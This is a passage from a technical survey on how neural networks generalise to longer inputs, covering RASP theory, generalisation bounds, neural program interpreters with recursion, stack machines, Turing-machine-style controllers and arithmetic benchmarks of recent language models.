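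Researchers explain such differences with RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which positions to read for each position, another averages the values at the selected positions, and a third applies a function to each position separately. A RASP program can decide whether 1011 has an odd number of 1s by reading every position, counting the 1s and checking whether the total, three, is odd.

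Plain RASP can express programs that a transformer can't run correctly on inputs of every length, such as checking whether a count is odd. A transformer's per-token layer has a fixed number of units, so its output can change direction only a fixed number of times as the count grows, whereas odd and even alternate forever. The network can store the answer for every count up to some limit but not beyond it. Later versions of the language are therefore more restricted. C-RASP programs can count positions and compare the counts, so they can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s but not whether the number of 1s is odd.

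According to *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025), Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a simple program in a restricted version of RASP. Huang and colleagues then proved part of this, showing that training on inputs up to some finite length is enough for any task that C-RASP can express. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the proof assumes an idealised learner that always finds a transformer that fits the training data perfectly and prefers simple ones. Real training may find neither a perfect fit nor a simple transformer.

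Izzo and colleagues ask how long the training inputs must be. They work with *limit transformers*, idealised versions that accept inputs of any length and whose position signals repeat with a fixed period. Take two of them, the true algorithm and the learned one. If they agree within ε on all inputs up to length N, they agree to about the same precision on every input. For one layer and limited numerical precision, a sufficient N is of the order of the larger of two quantities:

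2^(p/γ)  and  L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position signals, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, and τ is how far back the network can use exact distances.

The proof replaces a long input with a shorter one. Beyond length 2^(p/γ), rounding removes the contribution of all but the highest-scoring tokens, so the output depends only on the proportions of different tokens among those. In both networks, a shorter string with nearly the same proportions therefore produces nearly the same output as the long one, so if the networks give the same output on the short string, they must also do so on the long one.

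The bound grows fast. With 10 bits of precision, the first quantity is about 1,000 when the gap is 1 and about a million when the gap is 0.5. Doubling the number of different tokens multiplies the second quantity by 64. These are upper limits on the length required, so training on shorter inputs may be enough. The theorem also assumes that a transformer of this type can compute the task at every length.

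No such formula exists for transformers in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can learn every transformer that generalises across lengths, because the required length of the training strings cannot be computed. Even in one very restricted class, the strings must be exponentially long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls the C-RASP account the most predictive so far of which tasks extend to longer inputs, but notes that it gives no numbers. The paper supplies bounds for several layers at fixed precision but leaves open whether they can be made realistic. The theory is therefore a fair guide to which tasks are worth trying, but a poor guide to how much training data they need.

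### A network that adds a million bits

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) claims that a neural network can extend to longer inputs without losing accuracy. Its network, SEAD, has 99 parameters. After about 24 seconds of training on 16-bit binary sums, SEAD added million-bit numbers without an error.

SEAD gives each column of the sum a cell. At every step, one small network computes each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours, and the result is rounded to the nearest allowed symbol. The process stops when no cell changes. On random million-bit numbers, where carries are short, it stopped after 22 steps. When 1 is added to a binary number made of a million 1s, the carry has to cross the whole row, and SEAD took 1,000,001 steps and got the sum right.

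The paper derives SEAD's design from physical principles, but the Neural GPU, which failed on long carries, also applied one local rule everywhere for as many rounds as the input required. The two differ more in their training. The Neural GPU learned from sums and their answers, whereas SEAD learned from random states, each paired with the correct next state. Producing those pairs takes a program that already contains the exact rule. The paper leaves discovering rules from raw data to future work.

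This also explains the perfect scores. A cell and its neighbours can combine in only a limited number of ways. If the network handles each combination correctly, and every step rounds away small errors, the answer is correct at any length. The three tests were binary addition, parity and Rule 110, a simple simulated grid world. Each has a short local rule that was known beforehand.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) applies the same approach to multiplication. The two numbers become a grid that holds the product of every pair of bits. These products move diagonally, one cell per step, into a column where carries pass from cell to cell. A 321-parameter network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits correctly computed every random product tested, up to 4,096 bits.

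Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including transformers and Mamba. All of them learned to predict single steps perfectly but scored 0% when they had to run those steps in sequence on larger grids. Training a network to predict the exact next step is therefore not enough to make it work on larger grids, and its design matters too. Wei argues that the transformers failed because the weight they give each cell depends on how many cells there are.

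But the network is slow. At 4,096 bits, it updates 33.5 million cells in each of 4,106 steps, which is about 138 billion updates to compute a product that Python computes almost instantly. Wei acknowledges this and presents the work as an argument about why multiplication looked hard.

### Building the rule in, or letting the network find one

A researcher who knows the exact rule can also write it directly into a network's weights, without training. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, did this with a compiler that turns RASP-style programs into transformers. Their system, Neural Comprehension, attaches the compiled networks to ordinary language models. The language model writes the text, and a compiled network supplies the digits when an operation such as addition comes up.

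The researchers tested 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 40 digits. A language model trained on 10 to 20 digits got worse on both shorter and longer numbers, while the system with compiled networks stayed close to perfect at every length. The compiled parts are at most a thousandth of the size of GPT-3 and slowed the model by 1–3%. They can't keep working on ever longer inputs because, as explained above for parity, a fixed network that has to check counts needs a stored answer for each one.

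Exact arithmetic helped much less on word problems with large numbers. Weng and colleagues tested three language models on problems that mix addition and subtraction. On average, the models solved 9% of them with plain written working, 15% by writing Python code, and 22% with Neural Comprehension. Even with exact arithmetic, most answers were wrong, so the models must often have chosen the wrong numbers or operations.

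Compiling requires a person to know the rule. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that requirement in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*. Their Neural Language Interpreter learns its own set of basic operations during training. One part of the network takes a few input-output examples and writes a short program in the learned symbols, and another part executes the program one symbol at a time. The training data contains no programs.

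In one experiment, the network learned to shift lists to the left by 1 to 5 places. It developed one symbol for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two. For an unseen shift of 8 places, it used the first symbol four times and the second twice. It was 99% accurate on shifts of 6 to 10 places. It also reached 100% on short shifts after training only on long ones, and 91% on combinations of two operations it had trained on only separately.

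These results depend on a search at test time, which repeatedly adjusts the network's first guess at a program until the program reproduces the given examples. The first guess alone scored 0%, 0% and 17% on the same three tests. Removing the discrete symbols or the step-by-step execution also cut accuracy to between 1% and 5%.

All the lists had 20 items, so the network generalised to longer programs and not to longer inputs. Its programs have no branches and no operations with a variable setting, such as "add k". They also can't repeat a step until the input runs out, so the network would presumably need a different program for each length of sum, whereas one hand-written loop works for every length.

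### Long sums by current models without tools

Large language models have improved without this specialized training and design. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, early 2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the answers to random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made errors by 20 digits.

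Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 mainly made one of them, shifting one number by a few places before adding. It did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

In the second, the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Wen and colleagues' carry potential would predict errors in these columns, since both sums lie close to the boundary for carrying. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10. The errors looked largely independent, so the chance of at least one grows with the length of the sum. A 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns, and a model that gets each one wrong 2% of the time would get all of them right 74% of the time.

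Newer models do better on long inputs, especially when they write out their reasoning. Ni tested models on 44 kinds of number task, from addition to converting fractions. On inputs longer than usual, GPT-5.4 scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50%. Gemini 3 scored 63% with minimal reasoning and 85% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. On inputs of ordinary length, the extra reasoning lowered Gemini 3's score from 93% to 86%.

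In the most recent measurement, Mohsenvand tested models on 220 problems in autumn 2026. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. Every model could write up to 32,768 tokens. Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, is a hybrid in which a small model handles one column at a time and an ordinary program keeps track of the written work.

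| System | Correct out of 220 |
|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model inside Sketchpad | 23 |

The three strongest language models got every product right and made errors only on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 93% of those sums right, Claude Opus 5.5 90% and Gemini 4 Argon 68%. The open-weight models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens, which is easy to notice. But GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as its correct ones.

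## Networks trained to call exact subprograms

People add two 1,000-digit numbers by writing them down, working on one column at a time, and noting the carry. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a recurrent network to work the same way. The network only chooses the next program, while an exact interpreter moves the pointers, writes the digits and keeps track of which program called which.

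### One step of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter

For addition, the network works on a grid with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and all four pointers start in the units column. The network receives only the symbols under the pointers.

At each step, its input has three parts:

- the four symbols under the pointers, and three numbers (the *arguments*) passed on by the calling program
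- a list of numbers that identifies the program now running
- the network's own memory of earlier steps in that program

The network then produces three outputs. The first is a key, which the interpreter compares with the stored keys of all the programs to find and run the closest match. The second is a new set of arguments, which might specify a pointer to move or a digit to write. The third is the probability that the current program has finished. If it exceeds 0.5, control returns to the calling program, and the interpreter restores the memory the network had when it left that program.

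In the units column of 96 + 125, the steps are:

| Program running | What it calls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | ADD1 | Starts work on the column |
| ADD1 | A write command | Puts 1 in the answer row, since 6 + 5 = 11 |
| ADD1 | CARRY | Starts recording the carry |
| CARRY | Two pointer moves and a write command | Puts 1 in the carry row, one column to the left |
| ADD | LSHIFT | Starts the move to the next column |
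| LSHIFT | Four pointer moves | Shifts every pointer one column to the left |

The interpreter does no arithmetic here. The network has to learn, for example, to write 1 and carry 1 when it adds 6 and 5 with no incoming carry, but there are only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry.

Each column takes 7 calls, or 11 if there is a carry, so a correct 3,000-digit sum requires at least 21,000 calls in a row without a mistake. If errors are independent, a network must average no more than about one error per 30,000 calls to make 21,000 correct calls in a row half the time.

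### Training on full execution traces

Reed and de Freitas trained the network on execution traces that recorded every call and return. For each step, the trace gives the inputs above, the correct next program and arguments, and whether the current program should stop. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the correct choices. A network that learns only from problems and their answers, like the Neural GPU, gets no correction on individual steps.

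Traces also save memory during training, because the network can train on each subprogram separately. Bubble sort, for example, sweeps along a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, so its number of steps grows with the square of the list's length. But no single subprogram runs for more steps than roughly the length of the list.

After training on sums of 1 to 20 digits, the network made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Much of that success came from how the digits were laid out. Reed and de Freitas gave an ordinary LSTM the two numbers reversed and aligned in columns, and let it write each answer digit as soon as it had read the column. With twice as many training examples, it could add numbers of up to just over 2,000 digits. When the LSTM had to read both numbers to the end before writing anything, it barely got past 5 digits.

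Sorting was harder. The researchers trained the network on 1,216 bubble sort traces, 64 for each list length from 2 to 20. It sorted lists of up to about 60 numbers, whereas an ordinary LSTM given the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25. On lists of 20 numbers, the network was almost perfect after 8 examples, while the LSTM needed more than 250.

On lists of 60 or more numbers, the network moved the pointers the wrong number of steps in each sweep, although each swap and pointer move was still exact. The interpreter signalled when a pointer reached either end of the list, so the network had the information it needed to stop.

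### Recursive traces

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, attribute failures on longer inputs to the memory that the network carries from one step to the next within a program. The interpreter clears this memory at the start of each call, but the original ADD program loops over every column within a single call, so on a 1,000-digit sum the memory builds up over 1,000 columns. Training never covers that many columns, and the network may have learned to rely on the length of the training problems.

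They kept the network and changed only the traces. In the new version, ADD is *recursive*: it handles one column, shifts the pointers, and then calls itself. Each new call starts with a blank memory, so the network handles column 5,000 in the same state as column 5. Because ADD has nothing left to do after calling itself, the interpreter can discard the old call, which keeps the list of unfinished programs short.

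Bubble sort needs this change in three places: the repetition of whole sweeps, the steps within a sweep, and the return of the pointers to the start. Cai and colleagues trained three versions on the same 100 problems, all lists of just two numbers, and tested each on 30 random lists per length:

| Version | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 to 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% |
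| Recursive sweeps only | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Recursion in all three places | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison disadvantages the version without recursion, because training lists of two numbers give it almost no evidence that a sweep can vary in length. Reed and de Freitas had trained on lists of up to 20 numbers.

Quicksort is a better test because it splits a list in two and sorts each part, so the program has to return from one call and start another. It picks one number, the *pivot*, moves the numbers no larger than the pivot to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side. Both versions trained on four traces of 5-number lists:

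| Numbers in the list | No recursion | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 73% | 100% |
| 15 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% |
| 25 | 3% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

Here the version without recursion works slightly beyond its training length and then declines steadily, much like the networks described earlier.

Recursion made less difference on two other tasks when the training data were adequate. After training on 200 addition traces of up to 3 digits, the recursive and non-recursive versions were both correct at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. The other task was topological sorting, which orders the points of a graph so that every one-way link leads from an earlier point to a later one, as a student takes prerequisites before the courses that require them. With six training traces, both versions handled graphs of up to 120 points.

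The two versions' results differed once Cai and colleagues cut the training data further. They trained both versions of the addition network on five one-digit sums. The recursive one could add long numbers made up of those digit pairs, such as 822 + 233 when 8 + 2 and 2 + 3 were in the training set, and the non-recursive one couldn't. Neither had learned addition in general, since five sums leave out most pairs of digits. For topological sorting, the researchers trained both on a single trace from a graph of 5 points. The recursive version solved every test graph, up to 70 points, while the non-recursive version solved 6.7% of graphs with 5 points and none with 8 or more.

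### Proving that the network is correct

Thirty correct answers per length are still a small sample, but recursion also allows a proof.

The proof compares the network with a reference program, the ordinary hand-written program that generates the traces. It has four steps:

1. List every sequence of inputs that the network could receive within a single call when the reference program runs on some valid problem. If each call has a limited number of steps and each step has a limited number of possible inputs, the list is finite.
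2. Find a set of problems that together produce every sequence on the list.
3. Run the network on those problems and check that it makes the same choice as the reference program at every step.
4. Extend the result to all problems by induction. The network starts each call with a blank memory, so its choices depend only on the inputs within that call, and step 3 has checked them all. If it has matched the reference program so far, the grid is in the same state as under the reference program, so the next call also produces a sequence on the list.

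The network therefore takes each step correctly with probability q = 1. Errors can't compound, so it behaves exactly like the reference program on problems of any size.

For addition, the test sums cover every possible transition between two neighbouring columns, which is enough because each call to ADD handles one column and moves the pointers to the next. The check takes 20,181 sums, assuming that the two numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. The network, which had trained on 200 traces, got every sum right. The check for topological sorting took 73 graphs, and the check for quicksort needed only the list 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7.

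Without recursion, the proof fails at step 1 because a loop over the columns produces longer sequences for longer sums, so no finite list contains them all. Similarly, tests miss Mohsenvand's faulty attention head because it causes errors only on texts longer than any tested. Papazov and colleagues' result that no general method can determine when it is safe to stop testing still holds, but Cai and colleagues avoid this problem because they have the correct procedure to compare against and a limit on how much of its history each decision can depend on.

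The proof establishes only that the network copies the reference program, so a bug in that program would carry over. The researchers also derived the lists of possible sequences by hand, and a missing case would leave a gap in the proof. The bubble sort network in the table above has no proof, because its input includes the actual numbers and the list of cases became too large. Cai and colleagues instead proved the correctness of a variant that receives only the result of comparing two numbers. They note that the method doesn't work for inputs such as images of handwritten digits, where the possible cases are practically endless.

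### The interface and the algorithm

The change to bubble sort illustrates how the information a hybrid's network can read and the actions it can take determine which procedures it can learn, and how hard those procedures are to learn and check.

The quicksort network depends heavily on its interface. At each step, it receives its arguments and the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number under one pointer is at most the pivot, or whether the stack of unsorted sections is empty. It never receives a number from the list, so larger numbers don't make its task harder. The interpreter stores the boundaries of the unsorted sections and has commands that move a pointer directly to a boundary. An earlier version without some of these commands generalised just as well, but it needed more functions and inputs, and the researchers gave up trying to work out its list of cases.

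For topological sorting, the network receives colours that mark which points it has already visited, rather than the points' numbers. Every larger graph would include numbers the network had not seen in training.

The interface also affects the speed of the algorithm. Suppose a controller has no memory and one pointer, and its only input is whether the number there is larger than its right-hand neighbour. If it can only swap the two, step right or jump back to the start, it can sort by jumping back after every swap and stopping when it reaches the end. For a list of n numbers, this takes on the order of n³ steps. If it can also step left, it can move a number back to its proper place one swap at a time, and sorting then takes on the order of n² steps. Quicksort, which takes on the order of n log n steps on average, needs memory to store the boundaries of the sections it hasn't sorted yet.

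| Commands | Growth | Typical work for 70 different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, step right, jump to the start | n³ | about 38,000 steps |
| Swap, step right, step left | n² | about 2,500 steps |
| Pointer jumps and a stack of boundaries | n log n | about 400 comparisons, plus pointer and stack moves |

A slower algorithm gives the controller more chances to make mistakes. If each step is right 99.99% of the time, the controller that can step left finishes a 70-number list without an error about 78% of the time, while the one that has to jump back to the start does so only about 2% of the time.

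### Learning to use a stack without traces

Full traces take a lot of work to produce, and for many tasks nobody has a program that can generate them. In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained a controller using only inputs and correct outputs.

The Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine (NeSS) turns one sequence of words or symbols into another. Its exact interpreter carries out seven instructions. One reads the next input word, one replaces the top of the stack with words of the output language, two add and remove levels of the stack, two join stored pieces in a chosen order, and one ends the run. A neural controller chooses each instruction from the next input word, the top two levels of the stack and a small memory, so irrelevant parts of a long input can't affect the choice.

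Without traces, the controller could learn to read the whole input and then write the whole output with a single replace instruction, which would leave all the work to the network and none to the stack. Chen and colleagues discourage this by limiting how much one replace instruction can write and by starting with the shortest examples, where a proper sequence of instructions is easy to find. For each example, the training procedure searches for instructions that produce the right output and trains the controller on them. The trained controller then guides the search on longer examples.

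SCAN is a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Training outputs had at most 22 actions, and test outputs had 24 to 48. NeSS got every test command right in each of five runs, while the best network trained on the same data scored about 20%. An LSTM with a stack built from ordinary neural operations scored 17%, so a stack alone doesn't solve the problem.

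NeSS also groups words that lead to the same sequence of instructions, such as "twice" and "thrice". Without this grouping, two of five runs still scored 100%, but the other three scored about 20%. The training data included "around right twice" but not "around right thrice". In "jump around right thrice", the controllers from the three low-scoring runs applied "thrice" to "right" alone and produced 16 actions instead of 24. The interpreter carried out each instruction exactly, but the controllers issued the instructions in the wrong order. These controllers could still score 100% on the training data because it contained no examples that would expose the mistake.

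Chen and colleagues also trained NeSS to parse a small programming language, that is, to work out the nested structure of its code. The training set had 100 to 150 examples averaging about 10 symbols. In all five runs, NeSS was correct on every test input of 5,000 symbols, while networks without an exact machine scored 0%. An earlier parser that also controlled an exact stack did equally well. People still supplied a good deal of guidance by choosing examples that covered every construct in the language. Unlike the recursive networks, NeSS has no proof of correctness.

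### How much the training gives away

For sorting and addition, these networks learn very little. Someone has to write a correct program to produce the traces, decide where it should call itself, and choose commands that suit it. The trained network then does the same job more slowly, so the reference program is the better choice for anyone who needs a sorted list. Cai and colleagues name weaker supervision as a goal for future work. Papazov and Flammarion prove that traces of what a procedure reads, writes and does next are enough to learn any computable function. Training therefore does not have to show the procedure's internal state, but it still needs traces.

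Even so, the algorithm alone doesn't explain the results. In topological sorting, the traces with and without recursion contain the same pointer moves and writes in the same order, and differ only in how the calls are nested. After training on one trace, the recursive network solved every 70-point graph, while the non-recursive one failed on most 5-point graphs. The person who writes the traces chooses the nesting, but the nesting helps by limiting what the network can depend on.

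Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested this explanation with transformers. Their task was to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. They trained two six-layer transformers on the same recursive traces, one reading the full trace so far and the other only the part that belonged to the current call. Both were nearly perfect on traces of up to 595 tokens, the training limit. On longer ones, their accuracy was:

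| Trace length, as a multiple of the training limit | Current call only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The transformer that read the full trace ended up doing no better than guessing among the ten possible digits. Both networks had the same algorithm spelled out in their training data, so the algorithm can't account for the difference in their performance.

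Yang and colleagues also prove that a transformer reading the full trace can imitate one that reads only the current call, with little overhead. But training may find a simpler rule that fits the same examples. To check this, they planted such rules in the data. In one test, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. When the researchers broke this link, the transformer with the full trace copied the planted value 93% of the time and got 7% of the answers right. The transformer that read only the current call couldn't see that value when writing its answer, and it got 87% right.

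The decline to 76% on the longest traces has a different cause. Some individual calls in those traces were longer than any in training, and hiding the rest of the trace doesn't help with them. This problem doesn't arise in the proof for addition because every call to ADD has a fixed number of steps.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a language model that can call itself in a fresh context needs only a context of size S for computations whose length grows exponentially with S. They trained models on traces of logic puzzles and of Go on a 4×4 board. An exact solver produced the Go traces, so this modern version still relies on a program that already solves the task. They also point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read. If the answer depends on one fact hidden in a long document, some call has to find that fact,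 and dividing the reasoning into smaller calls doesn't tell the model where to look.

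## Small learned controllers with unlimited external memory

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter picks subprograms from a library that someone wrote for the task. A simpler kind of hybrid has no library. Its controller reads one cell of an external memory, writes a symbol there, moves to a neighbouring cell, and repeats until it stops. The controller stays the same size while the memory grows with the input.

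### Turing machines

Alan Turing described the *Turing machine* in the 1930s as a model of what a person can compute with pencil and paper. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head positioned at one cell. The machine is always in one of a finite number of *states*. For each pair of state and symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Any computer program can run on a Turing machine, though usually far more slowly.

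A machine that adds 1 to a decimal number needs only one working state. The head starts on the units digit:

| Symbol under the head | Symbol to write | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The next digit up | Stop |
| 9 | 0 | Move left and repeat |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

On 99999, the machine turns each 9 into a 0, reaches the blank cell on the left, writes 1 there and stops, leaving 100000. The carry can travel any distance because nothing in the table depends on how far it has gone.

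In the hybrids below, a neural network learns the table from examples, and an exact program stores the tape and moves the head.

### Why a longer input can contain nothing new

The table above has eleven entries, one for each digit and one for the blank. The sums 0 + 1 to 8 + 1 use nine of them, and 9 + 1 uses the other two. A learner that has watched the machine do these ten sums has seen every case that can arise when adding 1 to a million-digit number. The coverage argument generalizes this. If a controller's choice depends only on its state and the symbol under the head, it can encounter only a fixed number of situations, and once training has included all of them, longer inputs contain no new ones.

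Malach and colleagues turn this into a proof. Some pairs of state and symbol may be too rare to appear in any reasonable training set, so the proof allows a small error rate ε. Let M be the number of pairs and δ the tolerated chance that training fails.

1. Set aside every pair that turns up in less than a share ε/M of the inputs at every size. Together, these pairs affect less than a share ε of the inputs of any size.
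2. Each remaining pair turns up in at least a share ε/M of the inputs at some size. Let n₀ be a size by which this has happened for all of them.
3. Train on (M/ε) × ln(M/δ) examples of each size up to n₀. The chance of missing any particular remaining pair is then at most δ/M, so the chance of missing at least one is at most δ.

For a machine with 11 states and 4 symbols, and with ε and δ both at 1%, this comes to about 37,000 examples of each size. That is a worst case, and a learner may need far fewer. The proof gives no figure for n₀.

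Short training examples can be more useful than long ones. In the machine that adds 1, the entry for the blank cell matters only if every digit is a 9, which is true of one in ten random 1-digit numbers but only one in 10⁵⁰ random 50-digit numbers.

The argument depends on the controller reading nothing else. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027), a theory of how the brain extends rules to longer inputs, the problem is any quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count. He and Wu tested this by also giving their controllers the current step number. On arithmetic with remainders, which the controllers did perfectly without the step number, every controller came to depend on it, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. On three other tasks, including reversing a string, the controllers ignored the number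 and stayed exact.

He and Wu also measured how long examples must be to cover every situation a correct procedure can encounter. Reversing a string requires examples of 2 symbols, and binary addition requires 9. A learner that copies every action of the procedure, including its moves and writes, on inputs up to that length will also copy it on longer inputs.

A learner that merely gives the right answers up to that length may be following a different rule. For a correct procedure with 10 states, He and Wu prove that a controller with 120 states can match it on all inputs of up to 10 symbols and fail at 11, by using the spare states to count. The wrong procedures that Papazov and colleagues built do the same with only a few extra states, and they match the correct actions as well as the answers. Matching the actions therefore guarantees correct answers on longer inputs only if the learner's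 hidden state also corresponds to the procedure's.

The learner in the proof by Malach and colleagues avoids this difficulty because its training traces include the machine's state at every step. The learner is just a lookup table that records each pair and what followed it. Malach and colleagues expect similar results for a recurrent network trained in the ordinary way, but they have not proved them.

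### One call or many

Malach and colleagues prove that without tools, networks with a fixed-size memory, such as Mamba and LSTMs, must eventually fail on long outputs, however much working they write first. When such a network starts its answer, its memory holds everything it retains of the input, so it has at most one best answer for each value the memory can take. The 2,048-bit memory described earlier can take 2²⁰⁴⁸ values, or about 10⁶¹⁶. Two n-digit numbers have about 2 × 10ⁿ possible sums. Beyond about 616 digits there are more possible sums than memory values, and the share of sums the network gets right falls towards zero as the numbers get longer.

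The same proof covers single-turn use, in which the network makes one call before it answers. To add two numbers with a calculator, the network has to copy both into the call. Even if the calculator returns a correct 1,000-digit sum, the network has to hold that sum in its fixed memory while copying it out. In the single-call test by Malach and colleagues, Mamba only had to write an addition command with the two numbers in it. It did so perfectly for 5-digit numbers but largely failed on longer ones.

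With interactive use, the network can fetch one digit, use it, and fetch the next, so it never has to hold more than a few symbols. The second theorem, proved with the coverage argument, is that for any task a Turing machine can do, there are training traces from which a fixed-memory learner achieves length generalisation. These traces have to show the Turing machine carrying out the task.

Calling a tool many times doesn't help if the tool has a fixed memory. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, prove this by treating the controller and the tool as one machine whose state combines both of their states. If the tool has |M| possible states, a controller with about log₂|M| more bits of memory can do the same work without it. For example, one extra bit can replace a tool that tracks whether it has seen an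 odd number of 1s. By the same reasoning, a calculator that accepts only numbers of up to ten digits adds nothing to what the network could compute in principle, though it saves the network from learning an enormous table.

Zubić and colleagues prove that a small fixed controller can run any Turing machine if it has an unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along. Their example is checking whether two n-bit strings, given one after the other, are the same. Without a tape, the controller needs at least 2ⁿ states. With fewer, two different first strings would leave it in the same state, so it would give both the same answer when the second string matched only one of them. With a tape, a single controller works for every n by ticking off the bits in pairs.

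The tape can also hold the program. To run a machine with B states, the controller can write that machine's table on the tape and look up each step, which takes a number of bits of its own memory proportional to log B. Without a tape, a controller that has to make each step in a single update needs B − 1 values in its memory. The table is still stored in the controller's fixed parameters, and the intermediate work still takes up space on the tape.

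These results don't cover stacks, counters or full-scale tools such as Python, and Zubić and colleagues leave the classification of other tools to future work. They also show only what a controller could compute with ideal settings, not whether training would find them.

### Trained controllers with pointers

Malach and colleagues trained five networks on traces of the school method. In the addition trace, two pointers move to the last digits of the two numbers. The network reads the digit at each pointer, writes down the column's digit and carry, and moves both pointers one place left. When both numbers run out, a pointer moves back over the working to copy out the answer in the right order. Using this procedure, Mamba and the LSTM added numbers of up to 1,000 digits.

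For multiplication, the first number had up to 10 digits in training and the second had one or two. In a logic puzzle, the networks worked out the value of a chain of true-or-false formulas, using a command that searches the text for a variable's name. The table gives the largest size at which each network still scored about 5% or more, with its accuracy there:

| Network | Times a 1-digit number | Times a 2-digit number | Logic puzzle, trained on 10 formulas |
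|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 formulas, 98% |
| LSTM | 500 digits, 100% | 100 digits, 100% | 1,000 formulas, 100% |
| GRU | 500 digits, 100% | 100 digits, 100% | 1,000 formulas, 100% |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits, 79% | 14 digits, 12% | 1,000 formulas, 5% |
| Mistral-style transformer | 13 digits, 25% | 20 digits, 33% | 500 formulas, 9% |

The method uses one pointer for each digit of the second number, which never gets longer in these products. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers would need 1,000 pointers.

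The LSTM and GRU fell from perfect accuracy to 5% or less between one test length and the next. The coverage argument assumes a controller with a finite set of distinct states, but these networks hold continuous values, which may drift during a long run. In a separate test, Mamba trained for 800 steps on products of up to 20 digits gave stable results up to 1,000 digits in all five runs. Training for fewer steps or on shorter numbers gave less reliable results.

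The transformers had the same commands and traces. Being able to read the full history may have hurt them, as it did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral-style network reads only the last 512 tokens. That makes it a fixed-memory network under Malach and colleagues' definition, so their positive theorem applies to it as much as to Mamba. The theorem guarantees that some learner will succeed with the right traces, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary training of a particular network will.

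The Tower of Hanoi was the hardest test, and only Mamba solved puzzles with more than the 8 disks it had trained on. A full solution includes the position of every disk after each move, so it takes more than 42,000 tokens with 9 disks and 385,000 with 12, and one wrong token makes it a failure. Mamba's best run solved 49% of the 12-disk puzzles, which implies about one error in 540,000 tokens if errors are independent. All ten Mamba runs got at least 99.75% of individual tokens right, but 99.75% accuracy still allows almost a thousand errors in a 12-disk solution.

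The algorithm also mattered. The best results came from a method that alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. A recursive method, in which the network copies its earlier list of moves with the pegs swapped, got Mamba only from 7 disks to 8.

### Learning from what the expert does

Papazov and colleagues use a two-dimensional grid instead of a tape. The controller reads only its current cell. At each step it writes a symbol there, then moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops.

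The training traces come from a hand-designed expert controller. Each trace lists what the expert read, wrote and did next, but leaves out its internal state. Papazov and colleagues compare this to students who see what a teacher writes on the blackboard but not what the teacher is thinking. The network has to work out what to remember, such as whether there is a carry.

Their network, the *differentiable finite-state transducer* (DFST), is about as simple as a recurrent network can be. Its memory is a list of d numbers, h. When it reads the symbol x_t, it computes

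h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1}

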